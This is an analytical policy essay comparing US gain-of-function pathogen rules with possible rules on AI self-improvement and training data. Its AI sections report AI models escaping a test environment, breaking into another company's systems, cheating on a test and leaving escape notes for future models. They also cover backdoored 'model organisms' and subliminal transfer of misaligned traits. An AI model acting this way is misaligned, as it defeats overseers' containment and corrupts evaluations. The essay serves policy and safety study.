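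NIH officials later told GAO that the EcoHealth grant fell outside the 2017 framework for two reasons: nobody had shown that the new bat viruses infected humans, and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in humans. The first reason is weak on its own, because the framework could apply even if the starting virus was harmless. The second is a forecast, and officials also told GAO that they lacked data on how virulent or transmissible these viruses were.

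The dispute was still going in July 2026, when Paul, by then a committee chairman, complained at a Senate hearing that Fauci had used a "technical definition" to fund the work. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, agrees that a narrow technical definition applied, but traces it to a White House process and the government's biosecurity advisers rather than to Fauci's institute. GAO had to write its own definition for its 2026 review because the terms were still being debated. Its definition covered any research that changes a microorganism's traits in a way that could increase the risk of illness or death in humans.

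### A tenfold limit

For the EcoHealth grant, NIH also tried something closer to a bright line. In 2016 NIAID told EcoHealth that its planned hybrid viruses might fall under the funding pause, according to an audit by the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2023). Peter Daszak, who led the project, replied that the hybrids differed too much from the SARS virus for the pause to apply. NIH approved the work that July on one condition, described in the congressional *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022). If any group of mice infected with a hybrid showed more than one log of virus growth (a tenfold increase), EcoHealth had to stop and report it immediately. NIH later called the rule an additional layer of oversight, but notes reviewed by The Intercept (2021) show that NIH inserted the language at Daszak's suggestion.

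One advantage of the rule was that a laboratory could apply it by measuring growth, without forecasting anything. GAO reports that the rule also specified the baseline, which was the parent strain that supplied the hybrid's backbone. Officials told GAO that they chose growth as an indicator because they had so little data on the viruses' virulence and transmissibility.

In the fifth year of EcoHealth's NIH grant, between 2018 and 2019, the Wuhan laboratory infected humanized mice with several hybrid viruses. One unexpectedly made the mice sicker than a natural bat virus did, according to an NIH letter quoted by The Intercept (2023). The inspector general concluded that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately and that it failed to do so partly because NIH gave limited guidance on reporting. EcoHealth contested the finding that the experiment showed "enhanced growth". HHS OIG's *The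 National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* did not decide whether NIH or EcoHealth had interpreted the results correctly.

One problem was that the limit applied to how much the virus grew, but the result that drew attention was how ill the mice became. More viral growth often comes with worse illness, but not always. The letter to Tabak, who was then running NIH, also criticized EcoHealth for not specifying in its proposal how it would evaluate the viruses' ability to cause disease.

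NIH also depended on EcoHealth to tell it what had happened, and a numerical limit is of little use to a regulator who cannot see the measurements. EcoHealth submitted its fifth-year report nearly two years late, and House investigators rejected its claim that NIH had blocked it from filing on time (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). HHS debarred the Wuhan institute in September 2023 (HHS, 2025).

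NIH and prominent scientists say the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. The pandemic's origin remains disputed, but the growth rule would have the same problems whatever the origin was.

### Exemptions for surveillance and vaccines

The 2017 framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development, on the reasonable view that the country needs both. But exemptions based on purpose can cover risky methods. GAO presents the EcoHealth grant as an example of surveillance of naturally occurring pathogens. Collecting bat viruses was a large part of the grant, but it also paid for building hybrid viruses. NIH did not give the surveillance exemption as its reason for leaving the grant outside the framework, but a funder could have argued that the exemption applied.

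Vaccine research can raise the same problem. GAO's 2026 review describes work on vaccines that spread from animal to animal, including one against Ebola in African wildlife. GAO classed these experiments as gain-of-function research of concern because they increased the infectiousness of pathogens that can infect people, although they did not make Ebola more likely to spread from animals to humans. The vaccine exemption would apparently have covered such work.

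The government's biosecurity advisory board reached a similar conclusion in January 2023. According to Gounder, it called the definitions "too narrow" and recommended dropping the blanket exemptions for both kinds of work. It also wanted the rules to cover any pathogen that was at least moderately transmissible or at least moderately virulent, instead of requiring both properties.

A rule with too few exemptions can also leave a gap. CDC, which keeps the federal list of select agents, did not add the COVID-19 virus, so the select agent programme did not cover risky experiments on it. Officials told GAO that listing the virus would have hampered the response to the pandemic. Laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they identified it, and only registered laboratories could have done much of the research on drugs and vaccines. CDC can waive these requirements in an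 emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

### Work outside federal funding

Boston University said that it had no obligation to tell NIH about the hybrid virus because the university had paid for the experiment itself. But the team's paper acknowledged five NIH grants, and NIH asked for an explanation. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the team should not have cited three of them, including one that had helped pay for the platform used to make the hybrid but not for the experiment. The other two had paid for laboratory equipment that the team did use, and Waters thought it right to acknowledge those.

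It may well be correct that none of this made the experiment federally funded, but the hybrid would have been just as dangerous if NIH had paid for the mice. If a rule depends on funding, a university with federal tools and private money can avoid the rule by choosing which account to charge.

The select agent programme does apply to privately funded laboratories, but only if they work with something on its list. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily reported to the programme planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. That November, CDC listed certain hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus. The Boston hybrid combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, so it was not covered.

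GAO found that HHS does not otherwise oversee private research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. White House officials could not tell the auditors how much of this research exists. The officials had aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded research because they understood that federal money supported most such work. Lipsitch argued in 2022 that the rules should cover any US institution, regardless of who funds the work. CIDRAP reports that the July 2026 policy leaves that question to an interagency working group.

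### Researchers and funders classify their own work

By October 2022, at least three groups had planned or carried out experiments that put Omicron's spike into an early strain, and each handled the rules differently. The Boston team got approval from a university biosafety committee and the city's health authorities but did not consult NIAID. Virologists at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute contacted NIAID about nearly identical experiments. NIAID agreed to the work on the condition that the researchers would stop and report quickly if the changes significantly increased the virus's ability to cause disease in animals or to replicate in cells. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), internal committees decided that the agency's own study did not need the HHS review.

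All of this can happen without bad faith. Offord reports in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* that the Boston team's director called the reporting rules "a murky world". Gillum and Vogel point out that each institution interprets federal policy for itself and that the country has no standard procedure for internal biosafety reviews. Researchers also cannot use federal grants to pay for biosafety staff, so universities must find the money elsewhere.

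Scientists have an interest in deciding that their projects fall outside the rules, and so do agencies that want to fund those projects. The Intercept (2022) reported that, in the EcoHealth case, NIH let Daszak take the lead in setting the terms of his own oversight. GAO did not count a lack of independence among the 2017 framework's main shortcomings, and it noted that NIAID had a committee to check its programme officers' judgements. But the HHS group saw only the projects that NIAID referred to it.

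NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, has made the funding agencies' conflict of interest a central argument for the 2026 policy. According to Reardon, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. The new review body addresses this conflict, although the lead scientist still makes the first classification.

### Tuberculosis and the opposite error

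Five of these weaknesses mostly let risky work through, while the uncertainty about baselines could cause mistakes in either direction. The 2025 executive order showed how a broader definition could stop work that few people had considered dangerous. Under the order, NIH suspended 40 projects it had identified as dangerous gain-of-function research. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Reardon. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause the kind of outbreak these rules are meant to prevent.

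This could happen partly because the order's wording covers any infectious agent, and its seven outcomes include making an agent resistant to treatment. A study of how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug could match that description, even if its purpose was to find a better drug. The 2017 framework would probably not have covered the same study, because it applied only to pathogens capable of wide and uncontrollable spread.

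Other suspensions puzzled scientists because the projects studied the antibodies that the immune system produces against deadly viruses, and did not work directly with pathogens. None of the definitions since 2012 seems to cover that work unless it is read very broadly.

Unclear rules can also discourage research that nobody has suspended. Ho's laboratory grew the COVID-19 virus with antibody drugs to see how it would become resistant, and found many mutations that later appeared in Omicron's descendants. NIAID had not funded those experiments, though it supported related work. In the 2022 Nature article that Scientific American republished, Ho said he had scaled back the research and decided not to publish the findings because he worried about how NIAID officials would see them. This happened under the 2017 framework, which critics considered too narrow.

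### Reactions to the 2026 ban

The government's case for a broad ban is that some experiments are not worth doing under any conditions. The July 2026 policy states that in "clear cases" the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research in the US or abroad. In NIH's announcement, Bhattacharya said that dangerous gain-of-function research "can significantly endanger American lives". If one accidental release could start a pandemic, it makes some sense to lose some useful research to catch more of the dangerous kind.

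Even some supporters of tighter regulation doubt that this policy will work. Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, told Reardon that the ways officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He had been much happier with the 2024 policy, which he graded A minus and called clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He had also cautiously supported the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports, when other experts were already calling its wording vague and overly broad.

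Gronvall was harsher, telling Reardon that she thought the government intended the policy to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. The policy's text does not establish that intention, and officials deny wanting to obstruct useful work. But a policy can discourage research without being intended to, as Ho's unpublished findings show. The 2026 policy's heavy penalties also give scientists a stronger reason to avoid borderline work.

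The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight, but ASM (2026) warned that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than prohibit research that could help detect, prevent and treat disease.

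Better drafting could settle some of these complaints, but not the disagreement about what the research is worth. Of the eight experts GAO asked for its 2026 review, seven said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said it could pose safety or security risks. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses.

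## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Past attempts to define which pathogen research to regulate can help people writing AI rules only if AI research shares the features that made those definitions fail. Few writers have tested in print whether it does. Most of the discussion is in opinion pieces and forum posts, and hardly anyone has published a long argument against the comparison.

### Who has made the comparison

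Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, argued for the comparison in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023. By "God-like" AI he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously. He proposed treating attempts to build one like gain-of-function research, and regulating narrower AI like new drugs, which must pass clinical trials. In his thought experiment, researchers could work on God-like AI only in a highly secure facility, and could sell it only once it was provably safe. Hogarth described gain-of-function research as subject to "strict international regulation", but the US rules have mostly been conditions on grants, so his proposal would go well beyond them.

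*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), a more scholarly attempt, adapts the categories of "dual use research of concern" to AI models that generate text and discusses the limits of doing so. It addresses the dual use of the models themselves, which is a different problem from a model helping to build its successor.

After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, wrote an opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He called such incidents AI's version of "lab leaks". He considered copying the July funding ban too extreme for AI and instead wanted mandatory incident reports and, eventually, "speed limits" and brakes.

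The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* considers whether campaigning for a gain-of-function ban would teach people how to get dangerous AI banned. This use of the comparison would require the politics of the two fields to be similar, but not the science.

### "Gain of function" in AI writing

Writers on AI safety forums mostly use "gain of function" to mean deliberately building a dangerous or misaligned model to study it. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) The post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* defines it as giving AI systems abilities that "no sane person" wants them to have. The post contrasts these with ordinary capabilities, such as knowing how to cure cancer, but treats the difference as a matter of degree. It suggests that where recursive self-improvement falls on that scale probably depends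 on how seriously one takes AI risk.

One reply was that "all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter", and that the important question is how dangerous the new function is. This objection to the phrase is fair, but it applies to biology too, where US officials have spent 14 years trying to specify which functions are dangerous.

Researchers who build such models usually call them "model organisms", after laboratory animals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to mice with induced diseases. For example, researchers have trained models to behave harmfully only in response to a particular trigger, then checked whether safety measures could detect the problem.

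*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a post by a team at Anthropic, proposes a more elaborate experiment. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, but train it to give helpful and harmless answers. They label every input as either training or deployment, and give the model a private scratchpad that the grader never sees. After training, they change the label to "deployment" to see whether the model goes back to following the hostile instruction, which would mean it had learned to behave well only during training.

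The team conceded in its post that this research involves "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist", but said it would only fine-tune existing models, keep them private, and start with the smallest ones that could show the failure. It also argued that the models of 2023 were not capable enough to cause serious harm. That last argument is much weaker after the July 2026 incident, but the other points are still somewhat reassuring.

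This research differs from self-improvement in its goal. Researchers who build a model organism are trying to produce a bad trait, and they usually leave the model about as capable as it was before. Developers pursuing self-improvement, and their customers, want a more capable model, and any dangerous trait is a by-product.

An AI law that borrowed the "seek or achieve" wording of the 2025 executive order on pathogens could easily cover the wrong work. It would cover the safety researcher from the first day, because she is seeking a harmful outcome, but it might not cover a company whose agents were building most of its next model unless something went wrong.

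The case for making model organisms is also somewhat stronger than the case for enhancing viruses. An enhanced virus might never have arisen naturally, but companies are building more capable AI models anyway, and some of those may turn out to be deceptive without anyone intending it.

### What the two fields share

Researchers in both fields use the same methods for dangerous and ordinary work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified about 7,000 papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, in which scientists added or removed functions in pathogens. Scientists use the same procedures to weaken a pathogen as to strengthen it, and often do both in one study. Restricting advanced tools would not solve the problem, because about 21% of the papers used serial passage, which doesn't require them. Researchers grow a pathogen in one host or culture after another and let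 it evolve. In AI, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to fix customers' programs can also make it better at fixing its developer's training code. An inspector watching the training run could not tell which use the developer intended.

AI developers, like virologists, cannot always predict their results. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had shown that the bomb would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere. Hogarth contrasted this with AI, whose developers, he wrote, "cannot demonstrate likely outcomes in advance".

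Developers can use scaling laws to predict a model's overall performance from its design and the computing power and data used in training. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank IFP, notes that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. But such a forecast is little help in predicting a particular dangerous act. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the OpenAI models that escaped in July exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test they were taking.

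The people who know most about AI self-improvement have a stake in what others conclude about it. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report that Anthropic had commissioned on how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, because it said the evidence might help competitors. Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Its stated reason for the redactions may be genuine, but outsiders cannot verify it.

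Incentives in AI differ somewhat from those in biology. A virologist applying for a grant has reason to play down the danger of a project, whereas an AI company may have reason to play up the risky feature, self-improvement, because investors will pay for it. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, was starting a company in this area and raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion. Such a company could describe the same work as self-improvement to its investors and as routine engineering to a regulator.

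Finally, an error in either field may be irreversible. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading widely, or a model's weights once strangers have copied them. Fist and colleagues also describe a slower kind of damage. During cybersecurity testing, an OpenAI model reportedly left notes for future models on how to escape the company's containment, although their contents remain unclear. A model that pursued such aims while building its successor could weaken the successor's safeguards. This is still speculative, and OpenAI was able to pause training and tighten its controls after the July incident, whereas a laboratory could not halt a pandemic it had started.

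### Where they differ

Dangerous pathogen research is rare, even if the HHS review group should perhaps have seen more than four projects. But AI-assisted development is now the normal way to build a frontier model. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that "all the leading labs are quite focused on" self-improving AI. NIH's broad reading of the 2025 order stopped 40 projects, but an equally broad definition of AI self-improvement could stop frontier development altogether. That is a strong reason to avoid any rule that applies whenever AI takes part in the work.

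The AI industry is concentrated, though, which helps regulators. In 2023, Hogarth counted at least eight organisations raising money to build human-level AI. There are more now, but a regulator could still identify every company training the most capable models, which would not be feasible for laboratories that handle pathogens.

Biology rules also work through public grants, while frontier AI is privately funded. The main penalty in the U.S. Government's July 2026 pathogen policy is the loss of federal research funding, which would do little to deter a company with billions of dollars from investors. On AI, the policy only sets up a group of officials to monitor its use in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

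Governments have other ways to reach private companies. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to collect information from frontier developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it, according to Fist and colleagues. Lasting duties on developers will probably need new legislation. Passing a statute is harder than adding a condition to a grant, but a statute can cover every developer, whoever funds the work.

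Choosing a baseline is harder in AI. Boston University's critics had two known parent strains to argue about. Fist and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a new model could handle tasks more than three times as long as a model from a year earlier could, even if AI's share of the development work had not changed. A rule that compared new models with a fixed older one would soon cover all of them, while a baseline that moved with the industry would let capabilities rise indefinitely without triggering the rule, as long as they rose at the usual pace.

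Comparing a new version with the old one is easier in AI, however. A developer can keep the old model's weights and run both models on the same tests thousands of times, whereas the Boston University experiment used ten mice.

Hardware gives AI regulators another advantage. Serial passage needs little specialised equipment, while training a frontier model requires large, hard-to-hide data centres full of advanced chips. Fist and colleagues recommend that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing, and that government and industry build a data centre whose activity outsiders can verify. The technology for both still needs work. Even an inspector who knows that a large training run is under way does not know from that alone whether people or AI agents designed it.

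CSET could survey pathogen research by reading published papers, but nobody could survey automated AI research that way, because the information is mostly inside the companies. In 2020, OpenAI published the architecture, training method and data behind its GPT-3 model, and Fist and colleagues want the industry to return to that kind of openness. They want companies to report information including how they divide their computing power between training, experiments and serving customers.

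Commercial pressure is also far stronger in AI. Flu researchers paused voluntarily in 2012, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can safely slow down on their own, and want governments and other outsiders to impose restraint on everyone. If one company classifies its work honestly and accepts a delay, a rival that reads the definition more narrowly may overtake it. This risk also gives cautious companies a reason to support a rule that binds their competitors, provided somebody enforces it.

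### Which pathogen failures to expect

The baseline problem will probably be worse for AI than it was for viruses. A legislature could reduce it by naming the comparison model and the tests, but would have to update both every few months.

Letting developers classify their own work is the next most serious problem, because a developer could gain billions of dollars by reading the rules narrowly. The small number of companies and the visible hardware would help outside inspectors, but only if they had access to internal records. A rule based on what developers "reasonably anticipate" would add the forecasting problem, because neither developers nor regulators can reliably predict what a new model will do.

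Disputes over terms are also likely, because Anthropic and OpenAI already use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. If Congress used the phrase without defining it, a hearing in 2030 could resemble the argument between Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci.

Exemptions based on purpose would probably cause problems too. Lawmakers will want to protect safety research, including work on model organisms. But an exemption for safety research would have covered the agents that outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem in Anthropic's April experiment. Agents that can design and run those experiments may be able to do the same for capabilities research.

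The failure to cover privately funded work is the only one that AI law could avoid fairly easily, at least within one country. A US statute could cover every domestic developer but would have limited reach over companies abroad. Borelli thinks slowing American AI would be futile unless China slowed down as well, and Fist and colleagues want the two governments to start preparing ways to verify each other's compliance.

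## Could the line be drawn at training?

Training is what changes a model's weights, so it is an obvious place to draw a legal line. A legislature could ask what causes the changes, or what material the model learns from. Here is one draft definition of each kind:

- an approval test, covering "a system whose own outputs determine changes to its weights without human approval";
- a data quota, covering "a model trained on more than a set share of AI-generated data".

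Both look like clear lines, since an inspector could look for a signature or count words. Whether they would cover the right work depends on how models affect their own weights and how often this already happens.

### How a model can drive its own training

A model does not normally change its weights when it answers a question. For that to happen, someone has to build a loop, as in reinforcement learning, that grades the model's attempts, uses the grades to update its weights, and has the updated model make the next attempts.

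In 2022, researchers were already using models' own output to train them. In STaR, a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a similar loop to make a model less harmful. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit a list of principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. In a second phase, an AI compared pairs of answers, and its preferences supplied the score for reinforcement learning.

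Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went further with SEAL, a system built at MIT in which a model writes its own training examples. In their main experiment, the loop ran as follows:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes a "self-edit", which is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
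3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers compare five self-edits for each passage and train the original model to write more like the best one.

After two rounds of 50 passages each, the model wrote better study notes for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after studying one passage at a time and after studying 200 together.

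| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the reward loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the reward loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The second experiment used visual puzzles from a reasoning test called ARC. The model chose each self-edit from a menu of options, such as whether to rotate or flip the examples and how fast to train. After the reward loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test was small, with five self-edits on each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings.

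SEAL depended on people for its questions and reference answers. It was also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test each self-edit. The model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without human-written questions. The model writes a short computer program and an input for it, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output. The same model then tries to work out one of the three (program, input or output) from the other two. It gets a point for each correct answer. It also gets a reward for setting the problem. This reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and otherwise equals the share of attempts that fail. If the model succeeds on two attempts out of eight, the reward is 0.75. This pushes the model towards problems that it finds hard but can still solve, and they get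 harder as it improves.

The starting model had 7 billion weights and specialised in code. Training raised its average score on standard coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. But "zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the starting model had already been trained on a large amount of human writing.

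In one run with a different starting model, the reasoning included an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked for more work on safety. One odd sentence is weak evidence that the model had such an aim, but a loop like this can update the model again without anyone reading its reasoning.

### What came next in 2026

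*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. On AppWorld, a test that uses simulated everyday apps, an agent with 30 billion weights scored 59.67 after training on tasks it had set itself. The same agent scored 62.65 after training on the full set of human-written tasks.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues removed even the human text used to train the starting model. Two models began with random weights. One wrote small programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The second model got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, none of which it had trained on. This was a proof of concept, and the researchers used some natural data to choose their settings.

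Three projects from November 2026 are a bigger problem for anyone drafting a law, because they let the model edit the weights itself, without a training algorithm. In SEAL and Absolute Zero, an ordinary training algorithm still calculates how much to change each weight.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice problems and a programming session in which it could read and change its weights. Their software blocked all the usual training calculations. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Part of the gain seems to have come from making the model less prone to repeating itself. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its length limit. Of the first eight sessions in which the model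 checked an edit on reserved problems before submitting it, two produced clear gains, and the model withdrew its edit in five. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU, the type of chip used for AI.

Each of those sessions started from the original weights, so the gains did not compound. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) chained the edits together. In each of five generations, the current model wrote eight candidate edits, an automatic test on 500 hidden problems picked the best, and the edited model wrote the next set. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of about seven problems, and chance could explain some of it. The loop was closed, but the gains showed no sign of compounding, since the first generation brought the largest gain and the fifth brought none.

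It is unclear how capable a model must be to do this. Fan and colleagues found that models with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves when they tried, but *Self-WSP* (2026) reports that a model with only 0.8 billion improved.

### Testing the approval rule

The approval test would cover SEAL and Absolute Zero. It would also cover the November experiments, because it applies to any change in the weights, whether or not the change counts as training.

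But this definition would also cover much of the industry's ordinary work. In any reinforcement learning run, the model's own attempts determine how its weights change, and no person approves the individual updates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the making of six models in unusual detail. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, for jobs such as web search and tool use, and then merged them. Its small models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team collected examples of the repetition and trained the models to avoid it. That bug fix meets the definition, and so does a video site's recommendation system if it retrains every night on clicks that its own suggestions attracted.

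The word "approval" narrows this down only if the rule says what a person must approve. If a person had to approve every update, reinforcement learning would become impossible, since a run can involve thousands of updates. If one signature at the start were enough, every run would count as approved, including Absolute Zero, because a researcher decided to start it. The sensible middle course is to require approval whenever a new version replaces an old one. In Zhang and Li's experiment, this would have required four signatures over five generations. A reviewer could have checked each change, because their system stores every accepted edit as a short program that a person can inspect or undo.

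An inspector could easily check for those signatures but would find it much harder to check whether the signer understood the change. Zhang and Li give an example program that weakens a particular pattern in three of the model's layers. A reviewer could follow every line of the program and still not know how the model would behave on anything except maths problems.

The word "own" leaves a larger gap. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026. If a company's current model writes the training data for its next one, neither model has determined changes to its own weights, so the approval test does not apply. This is closer to what people fear from self-improvement than a model learning not to repeat itself is. A developer could also use this gap to avoid the rule. Zweiger and colleagues point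 out that SEAL would also work with two models, a teacher that writes the self-edits and a student that learns from them.

A legislature could close the gap by covering the outputs of any AI model, but the law would then apply to nearly every developer that uses synthetic data.

### Testing the data quota

A quota depends only on how much of the training material came from AI, not on who approved what. Developers already measure training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

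Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens of human writing, then trains it on 0.2 trillion tokens of step-by-step solutions written by an earlier model. The AI-written share is 0.2 divided by 10.2, or about 2%. A 10% quota would not apply until the developer used more than five times as much AI-written material. But those solutions may be the new model's only training in reasoning, so if the earlier model had a dangerous flaw in its reasoning, the new model may have had no other examples to learn from.

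Lowering the quota to 1% would not help much, because the model's reasoning could still come entirely from AI. The developer could comply by adding another 9.8 trillion tokens of human text, or perhaps by training on the same text twice, if the law counted repeats.

A quota for each stage of training would be harder to dilute. But in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so that stage would exceed almost any limit if attempts counted as AI-generated data. If they didn't, Absolute Zero would count as using no AI-generated data. Developers can also move the boundaries between stages. *K2-Horizon* describes adding records of agents at work well before the stage where they are usually added, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents models trained in a single stage.

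The quota also catches harmless models. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens used to train four of the K2-Horizon models, or roughly 45%, are synthetic. One of the four has only 3.7 billion weights, and its developers designed it for consumer hardware. The models in *It's All Training* learned entirely from synthetic text, so they would exceed any quota below 100%, although the smallest has just 56 million weights and poses almost no threat.

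Synthetic data on this scale is now fairly normal. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens that a contractor generated for the AI company Arcee. Developers do not always check the data they generate. The K2-Horizon team did not check most of its synthetic maths solutions or test most of its synthetic code. It argued that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict checking would make the data less varied.

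The quota also has no obvious level. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of synthetic data rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion weights to about 25% for one with 6 billion. The K2-Horizon team found that synthetic-heavy material such as maths helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, while web text became more valuable as models grew. Both results concern how well a model performs and don't suggest a share above which it becomes dangerous.

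### Who wrote the data?

To apply a quota, an inspector would have to sort the training data into human and AI writing, but much of it is both. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens in the Arcee report come from web pages that an AI model rephrased, so the model wrote the sentences but most of the facts and arguments came from people.

*It's All Training* describes a more extreme case. Its developers began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had AI models turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. Whether the result counts as AI-generated depends on what is measured, because AI models wrote all the sentences but the facts in them are mostly human knowledge. The developers grounded the text in Wikipedia partly to control which facts the models trained on it would learn.

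AI can also shape a dataset without writing any of it. Frontier developers, for example, use AI judges on a large scale to decide which human-written pages to keep. Many other training examples combine human and AI work, such as a maths problem written by a person with a solution written by a model. And some of the "human" text that developers collect from the web now comes from chatbots, usually without a label.

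A developer could keep records of the material it generates, and an inspector could check them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is a step in this direction because it asks developers for details of how they generated synthetic data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. But the published answers can lack detail. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of that model's summary, says that Anthropic describes its training data mostly at a high level. An inspector with legal powers could ask for more, but would still need a rule for how to count a rephrased web page.

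### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even with a perfect count, an inspector would not know what a model had learned from the AI-written part of its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

In the experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before. More seriously, the 2025 work found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models in a similar way.

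The effect also works through ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher could pass on a liking for an animal through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and that this worked about as well when the text contradicted the preference. An inspector who read all of that training data would have found nothing wrong.

Researchers still dispute how far this applies to real training. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small set of numbers to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and it usually faded when they changed the instructions given to the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding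 but reported essentially no effect in one of the models tested.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after full fine-tuning of a small model. It also found the effect, though far weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, which earlier work had suggested might be impossible. Among students that clearly picked up the preference, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had started from different weights and seen their training data in a different order.

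A company that trains each model with the help of the previous one is closer to the first case than the second, especially if both models were built from the same pretrained model. Traits can also persist through more than one round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains of models and found that when a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

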